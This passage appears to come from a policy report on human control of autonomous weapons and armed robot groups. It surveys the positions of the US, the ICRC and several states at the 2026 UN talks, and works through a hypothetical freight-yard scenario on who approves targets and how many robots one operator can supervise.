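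Under the directive, a weapon is semi-autonomous if it engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. Its software may find, point out and rank possible targets, and time the shot. A weapon that selects its own targets is autonomous, and senior officials generally have to approve it before development and again before it goes into service. Some systems are exempt from this approval, including supervised defences against incoming missiles.

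The street group would therefore probably count as semi-autonomous and not need the senior review, but only if the soldier's "yes" is treated as selecting a target. The software has picked this figure out of everything in the street, and the soldier has only declined to object. An American lawyer would say the soldier made the decision, while Amoroso and Tamburrini would place the same act two steps below full human selection.

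American officials have two main reasons for avoiding "control", one practical and one legal. The practical reason is that the word suggests operating the machine directly, whereas a commander can exercise judgement beforehand by deciding where, when and against whom to use a weapon. Varella (2025), in *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, an account of an online consultation in May 2025, reports the legal objection that "control" is a new term, that the laws of war don't require it, and that states read it differently. The objection has some force, since the definitions listed in this section do differ. But "appropriate" is no more precise, and under the American rule the army that uses the weapon also decides what is appropriate.

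The rule is now under revision. In a memo of 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered an updated directive to account for AI's growing capabilities, but no replacement seems to have appeared by late November. The Pentagon's targeting doctrine, revised in April, may indicate the direction of the change. It says the speed of war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", according to NDTV, though it also acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas.

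Admiral Frank Bradley, who heads US Special Operations Command, told a conference that he could imagine AI determining what to hit, but that humans must be confident that "it's going to deliver violence only where we intend it", AP reported. On that view, the decisive human act is to trust a weapon for good reasons, well before any target appears.

### The Red Cross and robots that fight infantry

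The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) acts as guardian of the laws of armed conflict. Its delegate told the UN experts in September that these laws require humans to "control the weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack", but not necessarily to control the weapon directly, according to the United Nations transcript. The ICRC draws much stricter conclusions from this than the United States does from a position that sounds similar.

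One proposal is for states to prohibit two kinds of autonomous weapon and restrict the rest. The first is unpredictable weapons, whose effects users can't anticipate and limit. This ban could be a real obstacle for decentralised swarms.

The second kind is any autonomous weapon that targets people. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes banning systems "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons" and systems whose target profile, the set of features the software searches for, represents a person. The quoted wording resembles the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 treaty that bans those mines. The ICRC finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons wouldn't create a significant risk of unlawful attacks, including on soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also expects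 police forces and criminals to acquire them.

Under the ICRC's proposal, a robot that finds and shoots infantry by itself would be illegal however good its sensors and software, because the objection is to the kind of target. The proposal would restrict other autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and missiles. These remain military however they are used, unlike the ICRC's example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers in the morning and civilians, such as schoolchildren, in the afternoon. A ground robot could therefore attack tanks by itself, within limits on place and time, but a human would have to decide before it fired at crew who had climbed out.

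Armies object that ground robots meet infantry in trenches and stairwells, so the ban would remove autonomy where armies most want it. They can add that tired, frightened young soldiers also shoot people who are surrendering. The ICRC's case is more persuasive on this point if robots are judged on the task itself rather than against the average soldier, because no public evidence shows that they can recognise surrender.

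The street group is outside the ban as long as it can't fire by itself. The ban may apply if the robots have an automatic mode, even if the soldiers never use it. The UN experts spent part of their last day on this question.

### What states want

China's position excludes very little, though it looks strict. In a 2022 working paper for the CCW experts, China divided autonomous weapons into acceptable and unacceptable ones. An unacceptable weapon is lethal, operates without human intervention or control throughout its task, can't be stopped once started, kills indiscriminately, and evolves by learning beyond what people expect. Acceptable weapons may be highly autonomous but remain under human control, and people can suspend them. If a weapon must have all five features to be unacceptable, then any weapon that people can stop escapes the ban. The street group would be allowed, and so would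 a group that fired without human approval. One defence of this approach is that a ban great powers would sign is more useful than one they ignore. But China would give up very little by signing this one, because hardly any army would want a weapon with all five features.

Russia accepts that there must be human control but wants each state to define it. Its delegate said in September that the forms and methods of control "should be left up to states to decide", according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, which is also an automatic transcript. He saw no convincing argument for new prohibitions and said autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war. By this standard, if the street group's robots were Russian, Russia's own rules would determine whether they were under human control, and an outsider couldn't find that they weren't.

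According to the United Nations transcript, Israel's delegate told the experts that existing law is sufficient and that people can exercise judgement through design, operating limits and mission planning. He opposed wording that could require a human determination each time a weapon is used. In Israel's view, a soldier's approval on the spot is one possible way to comply with the law, but an army could comply without it.

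The states that want a treaty include Austria, Brazil, Pakistan and Norway. Not all of them want a person to control every shot, and Norway's delegate said that human control needn't mean constant direct control. They want common rules because without them, as Austria's delegate warned in the United Nations record, there will be a "myriad of national approaches". By September 2026, 76 states supported negotiations, 70 of them parties to the CCW, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026). Those 70 are a majority of the parties, but the CCW works by consensus, so a single party can block the rest.

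### The elements of September 2026

The UN expert group adopted its final report early on 5 September 2026, after three years of work. The report contains a non-binding set of elements for a future instrument. A week later, the Dutch chair told the treaty's parties that these elements include a requirement for control and human judgment to ensure compliance with the law. According to the United Nations, Italy's delegate added that people may exercise this control directly or indirectly.

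By December 2025, the experts' working draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), had dropped "meaningful" and used "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The July 2026 draft shortened this to "human judgement and control", and the chair then reversed the order of "judgement" and "control". In its *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026), Human Rights Watch told the experts in January that "the characterization is more important than the specific term".

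Many delegations cared about the word order. Israel's delegate explained that "human judgment and control", read as one concept, suggests that a person controls the weapon continuously. Pakistan's delegate replied that if only the judgment is called human, readers may conclude that a machine can control itself. The disagreement is substantive because "control" without "human" might include a software rule that stops the robots in the street from firing near a school. Such a rule is useful, but nobody exercises judgment through it at the moment of the attack.

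The chair's draft allowed people to exercise direct or indirect control "provided they determine on the basis of the anticipated effects of the attack" that using the weapons will be lawful. Norway and Pakistan feared that a commander could make this determination in good faith before the mission and have no duty afterwards. Following an Irish proposal, Norway wanted people to "retain the capacity to give effect to such judgments" as circumstances change. Singapore objected that nobody could do this throughout an air defence operation, where there are only seconds to react. Norway answered that the capacity is needed only when the law calls for a fresh judgement. Pakistan distinguished care, which is a standard of conduct, from capacity, which is the ability to act. For example, a diligent commander who can't recall the robots has shown care but lacks the capacity to act on a new judgement.

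For the street group, this matters a great deal if the third robot spends two minutes getting into position after the soldier approves a target, because the man may have put his rifle down by then. It matters little if the gun fires as soon as the soldier presses the button.

The experts also argued about practical limits. Norway, Nigeria and the ICRC asked to restore a limit on the number of attacks a weapon can make before it needs fresh authorisation. This limit would be particularly useful for groups, because four armed robots can use up one broad permission much faster than one can. Human Rights Watch (2026) wanted to keep a measure ensuring that only a human can change the targets and the mission, and another on deactivating the weapon. Israel preferred to prohibit only changes that would violate the law. A robot group may reassign tasks whenever it loses a member, so whether the remaining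 robots may take over its targets could depend on which wording is chosen. France said after the adoption that limits on systems changing their own mission parameters were among the subjects still missing.

Before the report's adoption, the chair recorded an understanding that a weapon meets the definition if it "is capable of" identifying, selecting and engaging targets without human intervention in those functions, whatever its designers intended. "What matters is what a system is capable of doing," he said, according to the United Nations transcript. On this reading, a group of robots that aims by itself and waits for approval would be an autonomous weapon if someone could simply switch the waiting off. The definition is not a prohibition, but combined with the ICRC's proposed ban, it could outlaw an infantry-fighting robot because of a mode that its army never uses.

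The chair also said that people may determine a "specific group of targets" in advance, such as a formation they have identified. Ordering robots to attack the platoon in a particular trench is thus different from ordering them to attack anyone with a rifle, where the software determines who belongs to the class.

The United States has now accepted a text that includes the word "control", next to "human judgment" and tied to existing law, and its delegate praised "tremendous progress" on the human element. Türkiye joined on the recorded understanding that the words create no new legal standard and don't require constant direct control. Human Rights Watch welcomed the affirmation of human control and judgment but complained that Russia and the United States, among others, had weakened the text. The final version does not mention design and development, ethics, predictability, reliability,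 explainability or traceability.

These cuts affect robot groups more than most weapons. Engineers set the group's decision rule during design, and investigators need traceability to find out why one robot fired based on another's sighting. The chair pointed to a remaining requirement that people be able to understand the weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. This requirement may partly replace what was cut, depending on how states interpret it.

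### The decision of November 2026

The CCW's Review Conference, which meets every five years, had to decide what to do with the elements. Before it opened, Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol. They argued in Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) that without that mandate, further discussion would stall while armies deployed the weapons. In October, the UN General Assembly's First Committee had approved a resolution calling for negotiations, with the support of 163 states.

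The conference ended early on 21 November. It gave the experts 2027 and 2028 to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). Some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", so the mandate uses "develop" instead, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The United States and Russia opposed binding rules. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said the path to a binding instrument was "still open", while the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity.

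People assessing robot groups before 2028 cannot expect to have a treaty definition of human control. Existing law binds armies in the meantime, and anyone who applies a standard beyond it has to explain which one and why.

### Questions to put to any standard

The standards give much the same answer to these questions:

- Must a person exercise judgement before the group uses force? Yes, though the judgement may come long before the shot.
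- Must that person be able to foresee roughly what the group will do? Yes. Even China's narrow definition treats behaviour beyond human expectations as a mark of an unacceptable weapon.
- Must someone steer the robots all the time? No.

They give different answers to these:

- Does each attack need its own human decision? Article 36 requires one, and Israel doesn't.
- Has a soldier who approves the software's proposal selected the target? Probably yes under the American directive, and no on Sharkey's scale.
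- Must people be able to change their minds once the robots have started? Norway and Pakistan want this capacity whenever the law calls for a new judgement. Singapore considers it unworkable if it has to last throughout the operation.
- May robots ever choose human targets by themselves? The ICRC would ban this, while Russia sees no need for new prohibitions.
- Do we judge what the group does or what it could do? The UN description turns on capability, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven look at how people and machines behave together.

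## Deciding which choices in the group a person must make

The standards of human control differ in many ways, but they all require a person to exercise judgement before a robot group uses force. To establish whether anyone did, we have to find that judgement among many smaller choices, most of which software makes very quickly. The operator's approval is the easiest choice to see, but software may already have chosen the person to target, the robot to fire and the angle of the shot before the operator gives it.

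In a made-up example, a group of four robots is searching a freight yard for enemy soldiers. One is an unarmed scout with good cameras. Two, Gun A and Gun B, carry machine guns. The fourth is a relay, which passes radio messages between the other robots and their operator, who sits in a vehicle a kilometre away. The commander talks to the operator by radio from a headquarters.

### From entering the yard to ceasing fire

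One design method, which Verbruggen describes as function allocation, is to list every step of an attack and assign each to a person or a machine. A group of robots needs a third option, the group as a whole, because some of its choices don't belong to any one machine. For example, if the robots bid for a position and the best bid wins, the result depends on all the bids. Here is one possible design for the yard.

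| Choice | Who makes it | How |
|---|---|---|
| Entering the yard | Person | The commander orders the search and sets its boundary and end time |
| What counts as a target | Person | The commander picks "armed person" from a list that engineers wrote |
| Where each robot goes | Group | The robots bid for positions |
| Whether something deserves a report | One robot | The scout's software marks a shape or ignores it |
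| What the shape is | One robot, then a person | The scout proposes a label, and the operator accepts or rejects it |
| Whether to attack | Person | The operator approves this target |
| Which robot fires | Group | Software compares lines of fire and ammunition |
| Exactly when to fire | One robot | The gun waits until its aim is steady |
| Whether to fire again | One robot | The gun checks whether the target is still moving |
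| Whether to attack someone else | Person | The operator has to approve again |
| Ceasing fire | Person | The operator or the commander orders it |

The list of choices a person must make could start as early as a government's decision to go to war. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) cites an analysis that counts 24 stages between that decision and the attack itself.

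The choice to fire again is easy to overlook, and this design wrongly leaves it to the gun. Brehm (2019) points out in *Targeting people* that attackers must spare anyone who is defenceless because of wounds or unconsciousness. A man wounded by the first burst may still be moving, and the gun would then shoot him again without anyone considering whether the law now protects him. The designers could fix this by making each approval cover a single burst, so that the operator has to look before approving the next one.

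### Which choices a person has to keep

A common answer is that a person must make the final choice. Small Wars Journal (2026) discusses an unconfirmed report of a test in which a machine decided to engage. It contrasts this with current American practice, where AI may help to detect, identify and prioritise targets but a human has the final say. In the yard, however, the operator's approval isn't the final choice, because after the operator presses the button, software still chooses which robot acts and when.

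Van Diggelen's team at the Dutch research organisation TNO offers a better test. People should make every moral decision, meaning any that affects human values such as physical safety or privacy. Machines may carry out these decisions but not make them. A guided torpedo only carries out a decision, because the crew chose the target ship before launch. A naval mine that explodes when it recognises a certain kind of ship by its sound is a less clear case, as is an uncrewed boat that attacks whatever it classifies as a threat. The team admits that there is no sharp boundary. Whether a machine is making a decision depends on how much freedom it has in interpreting what people told it to do.

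By this test, the choice of which robot fires may be a moral decision even though it looks technical. Suppose Gun A's line of fire passes through the target into an earth bank, while Gun B's passes through it into a canteen. Choosing Gun B puts everyone in the canteen at risk. The operator should therefore see both lines of fire before approving the shot, or the commander should forbid any line of fire that crosses the canteen.

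*Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), which is about robot swarms in disaster response, lists what people and institutions should control, including the mission's purpose and boundaries, escalation and "morally significant classifications". Searching, mapping and detecting hazards can be left to the swarm. That division works less well in a freight yard, where a detection can lead to someone's death within seconds. But classifications belong on the list, because whoever decides what the software will label an "armed person" influences every later attack. That person may be an engineer who has never seen the yard.

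Van Diggelen's team recommends finding the choices that matter in a particular mission by working through scenarios with soldiers, ethicists and representatives of civilians. The scenarios should cover both the mission going to plan and what could go wrong, and the participants look for moments when values conflict. For example, sending a robot into a house to look for terrorists invades the residents' privacy to protect other people, so a person should decide whether it goes in.

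People also disagree about when the human choice should come. In *Synthesized Command & Control*, first published in Breaking Defense (2026), Annett and Giordano (2026) call the usual rule, that no machine may use lethal force without human approval, as wrong as it is obvious. They argue that when an AI prompts someone to approve or veto a strike, it is "already far too late in the flow". They propose building human guidance into the algorithm early, so that people's choices limit the automated ones rather than the reverse.

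They have a point, because the operator in the yard can reject a figure that the scout marked but can't do anything about one it missed. However, early guidance can't take account of facts that don't exist yet, such as whether the man by the crane has just put down his rifle. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes that Congress require a minimum of human involvement in lethal engagements. It argues that autonomy is most useful when communications fail, which is also when AI is most fragile and no human can step in.

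Van Diggelen's team would combine the two by having people make as many moral decisions as possible beforehand, when they have time to think, while keeping the ability to adjust the plan as events unfold. The researchers had eight soldiers walk through a virtual mission on a treadmill with unarmed, dog-shaped robots. Some of the soldiers said that control was important but shouldn't require them to approve many of the robot's activities. They also felt less in control when they didn't know what an out-of-sight robot was doing. A simulation with eight people is limited evidence, but the results suggest that an army can't solve the problem by giving soldiers more controls to operate.

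### Four ways to direct a group

A person who keeps a choice also needs a way to impose it on the robots. The operator can give orders to each robot, to a leader robot or to the whole group, or set goals and limits and let the robots work out the rest.

An operator who gives orders to each robot knows what every robot is supposed to be doing. For large swarms, *Robotic Swarms* (2020), a brief from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), calls commanding each robot individually counterproductive and probably impossible. With four robots it is practical, within the limits of one person's attention. Verbruggen adds that remote steering works only with little or no signal delay and constant updates on the group's state. In a yard full of steel containers, the signal may be delayed and the updates may be interrupted.

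An operator who directs the leader of a centralised team gives only one order, which saves time but leaves the operator knowing less about what each robot is doing. Information about the group also has to travel back through the leader, which causes delays, and more layers of command make the delays longer. The operator may therefore see Gun B where it was several seconds ago.

The operator broadcasts an order to the whole group, and each robot decides how to carry it out. The operator might choose the order from a playbook, a set of tactics that programmers have prepared. Verbruggen expects playbooks to be the most common method on the battlefield, but she warns that they reflect what the designers intended rather than what the operator wants. For example, if the playbook offers only "surround" and "withdraw", the operator can't use it to tell the robots to wait when somebody seems to be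 surrendering.

A broadcast order can also have the opposite of its intended effect if it arrives while the swarm is still rearranging itself after the previous one. For example, Verbruggen says repeated orders to join together may further scatter a swarm that has partly broken apart. Operators sometimes do better to wait, which is hard to accept under fire. An order to cease fire can't wait, though, so it should go directly to each weapon and not depend on how the group regroups.

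The loosest method is to set goals and limits. UNIDIR describes swarms that receive a goal and weigh the drawbacks and benefits of possible actions. Limits on time and area restrict where and for how long the robots can act, but not what they do. Operators can also change settings such as the distance between robots, or place virtual beacons on the shared map to attract or repel them. Engineers mostly fix such settings during development because the effects are hard to predict. Using the beacons requires an operator who knows the swarm very well.

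In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) make the best military case for having people set goals and limits for the robots. They propose extending mission command to robots. Under mission command, commanders give soldiers a purpose and limits and let them choose the means. An enemy who jams the radio can defeat a group that needs constant instructions, and constant human control also sacrifices the speed that armies want from autonomous machines.

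The paper's own table of the principles of mission command, which draws on earlier work, shows that the comparison holds only partly. It lists machines as competent and able to accept risk, but unable to share mutual trust. It has "yes and no" for understanding, the commander's intent, orders and initiative. Hepworth and colleagues acknowledge that in complex surroundings a machine is more likely to misread its task and exceed what the commander would accept. In the yard, "clear the yard of enemy soldiers by four o'clock" could be a good order for the robots' movements, but if it also authorises them to fire, the commander will not know whom they will attack.

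An army can mix these methods. The operator could set goals and limits for movement and still approve each target individually. Devitt (2023) recommends breaking down a swarm's decisions before the mission and running many simulations, so that commanders can see what their instructions lead to.

### Three group decision rules

The robots also need a group decision rule to turn their separate readings into one action. Burak Oktenli, who works on the governance of autonomous systems, describes three such rules in *Whose Decision Was It?* (2026), an opinion piece published by the Lieber Institute. He writes about aerial drones in Ukraine, but the rules could equally apply to ground robots.

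Under a unanimity rule, the group attacks only when every member has met its own threshold for targeting. Oktenli places the human decision in the members' separate confirmations. In Ukraine's early drone teams, people made these confirmations explicitly and on the record, which makes it fairly easy to trace who was responsible. But the rule itself doesn't require a person to confirm. If each threshold is a confidence score, the scout and both guns can all reach 90 per cent without a person making any decision.

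Under the sufficiency rule, an operation succeeds when enough members reach their targets, and the planners accept losing the rest. People then make their decisions mostly at the planning stage, when they choose the targets, how many machines to send and what losses to accept. Oktenli warns that responsibility spreads across the whole operation, because no single drone's conduct shows whether the attack was lawful.

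This rule is about success, however, and doesn't determine who approves each strike. Oktenli opens with Operation Spider's Web, in which Ukraine sent about 100 drones against Russian airbases in June 2025. Such an attack can succeed even if many drones are lost, yet each drone reportedly had its own pilot. People stop approving strikes only if the designers also let the machines choose targets. The designers could, for example, have the group fire if two of three robots agree, but the robot that disagrees may be the only one that can see a child.

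Under the leader rule, one machine coordinates and the others follow. The human decision is which limits to set for the leader, and Oktenli asks whether the person who set them understood what the followers would do. If the scout leads and mistakes a broom for a rifle, both armed followers will treat it as a rifle too.

Oktenli concludes that the design fixes the group's rule, including where a person must decide, before the mission starts. Oktenli also concludes that a commander can't later point to a human decision that the design never required. This second claim seems right, because if the software has no step at which it waits for a person, the operator can't add one by radio while Gun A is aiming.

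The first claim is too strong, because many designs leave room for choice. Verbruggen contrasts two American missile systems. Commanders on ships with the Aegis system write specific rules for each mission, while operators of the land-based Patriot choose among modes that engineers have programmed. A commander can also require more human approval than the design does, for example by ordering the operator to approve every target when the software would allow automatic fire. That safeguard is weaker than a built-in one, since a tired operator can ignore the order, but it still changes where a human decides. Oktenli himself wants weapons reviewers to say where human judgement sits "in each mode of operation", so he assumes that a weapon may have several modes.

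At the other extreme, some decentralised swarms have no written rule, because programmers arrived at the group's behaviour through many trials and small adjustments. A reviewer therefore can't simply look up where the human decision is. In general, a reviewer can tell from the design where a person could decide, but needs the commander's orders and the mission records to establish where a person actually did so.

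### How much one approval covers

An operator who presses a button may be approving a single shot or several hours of shooting, and the screen could look the same in both cases.

| What the person approves | What the person has decided | What the group still decides |
|---|---|---|
| One shot | This target, from this gun, now | The exact instant |
| One named target | This target, until the approval expires | Which gun fires, from where and how often |
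| One class of target, in an area, for a set time | The kind of target, the place and the hours | Who fits the class, in what order to attack them, and how |

A "named" target needn't have a known name. It is a particular person or object that the approver has identified.

The important change comes when a person approves a class of target instead of a particular one. Suppose the commander approves attacks on "armed persons in the yard until four o'clock". At ten past three a man walks in through a side gate, the scout labels him "armed person" and Gun A shoots him. The army has a record that a human approved the attack beforehand, so it might describe the group as having a human in the loop, even though nobody decided to attack this man. If the operator was watching and had time to stop the gun, the operator was on the loop. If the operator was busy elsewhere, or Gun A fired within a second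 of the scout's report, the operator was out of the loop in practice.

Definitions differ on whether the commander's earlier approval counts. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) quotes one that describes out-of-the-loop weapons as selecting targets and using force "without any human input or interaction". A government lawyer could argue that the commander's order was human input. The Pentagon's definition, quoted in JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026), covers weapons that, once someone has activated them, can select and engage targets "without further intervention by an operator". The word "further" means that the earlier order does not count. A Dutch definition in *Ethical Oversight Under Fire* (Schipper, 2025) explicitly places the human decision at deployment, when people send out a weapon that then attacks whatever matches criteria they set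 beforehand.

A useful test of an approval is whether it could lead to an attack on someone the approver has never identified. The wording alone doesn't always show this. For example, approving an attack on "any armed person in that doorway for the next five seconds" is practically the same as approving a specific target if the operator can see one man standing there.

A commander who approves a class of targets also approves attacks on people the software puts in that class by mistake. Article 36's *Target profiles* (2020) suggests building rules around the target profile, because it is the pattern the weapon responds to. The commander has approved an attack on anyone in the yard whom the scout's software labels an armed person. If one label in twenty is wrong and the scout labels forty people in two hours, we should expect two wrong attacks. With named targets, an operator might catch both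 mistakes, depending on how carefully the operator looks.

Broad approvals can sometimes be justified. *Increasing Complexity* (2023), by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, explains that some older defensive weapons were easier to control because their users were close by and could notice changes, and because the targets were simple, such as shells in the sky. A commander could reasonably argue for approving fire on all incoming shells for an hour. Neither condition holds when the user is watching a freight yard from a kilometre away and drivers may be hiding there.

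The approver also needs to know more as the approval gets broader. According to *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, control begins with an operator and a commander who thoroughly understand the weapon and know what else is in the target area. A good picture of that area might be enough to approve one shot, but for an approval that lasts two hours, they need a forecast of who will come through the gate.

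### One approval, step by step

Now suppose the commander is more careful. At two o'clock the commander orders the search, limits it to the fenced yard, sets it to end at four, and tells the operator to approve each target separately. At twenty past two the scout marks a figure beside a crane and labels it "armed person". The relay passes the picture to the operator and the figure's position to both guns. The group's software compares the lines of fire and assigns Gun A. The operator sees the scout's picture and the view from Gun A, which shows a man with a rifle in front of the earth bank. The operator gives Gun A approval to fire one burst at this man within the next twenty seconds. Gun A steadies its aim and fires.

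The scout's software proposed the man as a target and the operator chose him, within limits that the commander had set. The group chose which gun would fire, but the operator knew which one it was and what stood behind the man. The gun alone chose when to fire, within a window of twenty seconds.

Suppose instead that a wagon rolls in front of Gun A before it fires, and the group reassigns the shot to Gun B. The target is the same man, but from Gun B's position the canteen is behind him. The operator judged the danger to bystanders for Gun A's line of fire, and that judgement doesn't apply to Gun B's. The approval should lapse, and the software should require a new one, with Gun B's view on the screen.

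An officer could raise the serious objection that the man may escape or kill somebody during the delay. The operator can avoid this delay by checking both lines of fire in advance and approving both guns if both are safe. The operator shouldn't approve "the group" and leave the software to determine what is behind the man.

The approval might also be attached to the gun, so that the operator's button unlocks Gun A for twenty seconds. The wagon hides the man, another person steps into the gap, and Gun A fires at that person. The record contains a valid approval for Gun A at that time, but the operator never approved an attack on this person.

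A second person could also appear while the first is still in view. If the newcomer is an unarmed driver standing next to the soldier, somebody has to weigh the danger to the driver, because the operator's approval assumed that the soldier was alone. If the newcomer has a rifle, approval to attack the first man doesn't extend to him, whereas the earlier approval to attack all "armed persons" would. The newcomer may instead be treating the first man's wounds, in which case attacking either of them could be unlawful. The duty to verify the target applies to the newcomer too, and a fresh look at the picture is feasible here.

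The gun should therefore hold fire when the scene changes and return the choice to the operator. Van Diggelen's team describes a similar pattern, in which the machine only detects that a situation has become morally sensitive and a person decides what to do. But the software can return a choice only if it detects the change, and it may miss a driver behind the crane. The operator also needs enough time and information to take over, and without them may be blamed for failures caused by bad design.

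### Signs of a bad allocation

The clearest sign that the group made the choice is that nobody can name the person who chose the target. Schipper interviewed eleven people with operational, legal and technical roles in the Dutch military and found that delegating authority in the targeting process was one of three persistent weak points. Someone investigating the yard case could ask the commander, the operator and the engineer separately who chose the dead man. The commander may name the operator, the operator may say that the software had already marked him, and the engineer may say that the commander set the criteria. If so, the group chose him, even if the record shows that a person approved the choice.

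The second sign is that approval applies to a robot rather than a target, which the approval record may reveal. An entry such as "Gun A released, 14:21" doesn't identify whom the operator meant to target. A better entry identifies the target and includes the picture the operator saw, the line of fire, the number of bursts and the time the approval ended.

A reviewer can check for other signs on paper before the mission. The allocation is probably bad if an approval stays valid after a change of gun even though no one has checked the new line of fire, if an approval has no end time, or if the list of choices leaves out firing again.

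## How many robots one person can supervise

Before approving one burst in the freight yard, the operator looked at the scout's picture, the view from Gun A and the earth bank behind the man. Each look takes time, and an operator with more robots has to look more often. Beyond some number of robots, the operator must either keep them waiting or look less carefully.

### The basic estimate

Engineers call the number of robots that one person can manage "fan-out", and they have a simple formula for it:

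*robots per operator = (time a robot can work alone ÷ time each intervention takes) + 1*

If a robot can work alone for four minutes and each intervention takes one minute, one operator can supervise five robots. The operator sets the first robot going, spends a minute on each of the other four, and returns to the first just as it needs attention again.

A robot's time alone is how long an operator can ignore it before its performance falls below some minimum, as Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues (2023) of the defence company Northrop Grumman explain in *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation*. Somebody has to choose that minimum. It might be enough for a robot mapping a building to keep moving, but the minimum for an armed robot has to include not attacking the wrong person.

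The number varies greatly with the task and the software. In a search-and-rescue experiment, *Plan or not* (2014) reported 2.30 robots per person when the robots could plan for themselves and 1.66 when they couldn't. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) describes an earlier simulated search in which adding robots beyond about eight brought little benefit. *FleetScape* (2026) applied a version of the formula to inspection drones, each of which needed its pilot about every 263 seconds. Taking over a drone by hand took about 38 seconds, so a pilot who had to do that every time could manage about seven. None of these tasks involved approving the use of force. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (2026), Hunt, Landowska and colleagues consider it impractical to name one number for all swarms.

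The formula also leaves out things that matter for armed robots. It assumes that two robots never need help at once, and it counts an intervention as finished whether or not the operator decided correctly. It also assumes that the operator has nothing else to do, whereas Young and Kott expect the soldier in charge of robots guarding a building to keep fighting with the platoon, with little attention to spare. The 38 seconds in *FleetScape* include five for the pilot to take in the drone's situation. Five seconds may be enough to see that a drone is about to hit a wall, but deciding whether a man is surrendering will often take longer.

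### Why approving force is harder than directing movement

A person can direct a large group because one order can move many robots. Taranta and colleagues describe how the operator's effort grows with the size of the group. If the robots work independently and each needs its own orders, doubling the number of robots doubles the effort. The effort grows faster when robots must coordinate closely, as when two vehicles push a box by its corners and the operator keeps switching between them to straighten it. But if one order covers the whole group and software works out the details, the effort may hardly grow.

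Commanding robots as a group doesn't reduce the work of approving targets one by one. An operator can send twenty robots across a field with a single order, but if they find twelve people on the other side, the operator has to look at each one. A single order can cover all twelve only if the operator approves a class of targets, and then the software determines who belongs to it.

Requests to use force also differ from movement orders in their timing. An operator can usually choose when to send the robots to the next street but not when they will find somebody there, so the requests are unpredictable. They also tend to arrive together, because several robots may see the same enemy squad when it opens fire.

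A low average workload can hide periods when several robots need the operator at once. *Reverse to Advance* (2026), a study of robots that learn manual tasks, estimates that ten robots would occupy one operator for between 8.5 and 30.8 per cent of the time, depending on the task. The estimate extrapolates from a single robot, and the study warns that such averages "do not bound simultaneous alerts or waiting times".

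A made-up example shows how waiting times grow. Each robot raises a request every five minutes on average, at random moments. The operator takes 30 seconds on average to decide, with some decisions much quicker and others much slower, and answers the requests in order. For a queue of this kind, the average wait is:

*average wait = decision time × busy share ÷ (1 − busy share)*

The busy share is the fraction of the operator's time spent on decisions. Six robots raise six requests in five minutes, and the operator takes an average of 30 seconds to decide each one, or three minutes in total. The busy share is therefore 0.6, and the average wait is 30 × 0.6 ÷ 0.4, or 45 seconds.

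| Robots | Share of time spent deciding | Average wait before the operator looks |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 7.5 seconds |
| 4 | 40% | 20 seconds |
| 6 | 60% | 45 seconds |
| 8 | 80% | 2 minutes |
| 9 | 90% | 4.5 minutes |
| 10 | 100% | Grows without limit |

The basic formula gives exactly ten for these robots, since each can work alone for four and a half minutes and needs half a minute of attention. When requests arrive at random, however, the queue keeps growing with ten robots, so ten is not a safe working number.

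With a human in the loop, the robots hold their fire while they wait, so the delay doesn't by itself cause a wrongful attack. But soldiers who need the robots' help may die during the delay, and the operator is judging a picture that is several minutes old unless the robot sends a new one.

Long queues also give the operator a reason to rush. If the operator with nine robots spends 20 seconds on each decision instead of 30, the average wait drops from four and a half minutes to 30 seconds. The easiest way to save those ten seconds is to accept the software's label without checking it, which is one way overload can increase automation bias. Waits would probably be longer in a real battle than in this example, because the requests would come in clusters.

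### When the robots fire unless someone stops them

With a human on the loop, robots don't wait for approval to fire. In another made-up example, a robot raises an alert and fires ten seconds later unless the operator orders it to stop. The alert takes two seconds to reach the operator, who is already watching the screen. The operator takes six seconds to look and decide to stop the robot, and the order takes one second to arrive. That is nine seconds after the alert, one second before the robot would have fired.

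Now suppose two robots raise alerts at the same moment. The operator finishes looking at the first alert after eight seconds and the second after 14. The order to stop the second robot arrives at 15 seconds, but that robot fired at ten. The operator made no mistakes and worked as fast as before, but had no control over that shot.

The operator could stop both only if the second alert came more than five seconds after the first. If nine robots raised alerts as often as in the queue example, about one alert in seven would come within five seconds of the one before. A longer countdown helps, but it has to be more than 15 seconds for two simultaneous alerts and more than 21 for three. A single extra second of radio delay, for instance from jamming, would make even one alert impossible to stop in time.

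When a supervisor gets more requests than they can review, robots that need approval to fire (human in the loop) fire late or not at all, while robots that fire unless the supervisor stops them (human on the loop) fire at people whom nobody has looked at.

Designers could add one button that stops every gun. If the operator presses it after the first look, it stops both robots' guns at second nine, but it also stops a gun that is protecting soldiers from a real attacker. Designers could instead start a robot's countdown only when the operator opens its alert. That protects the operator's time to decide but gives up some of the speed that makes armies want supervised fire.

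### The OFFSET trials

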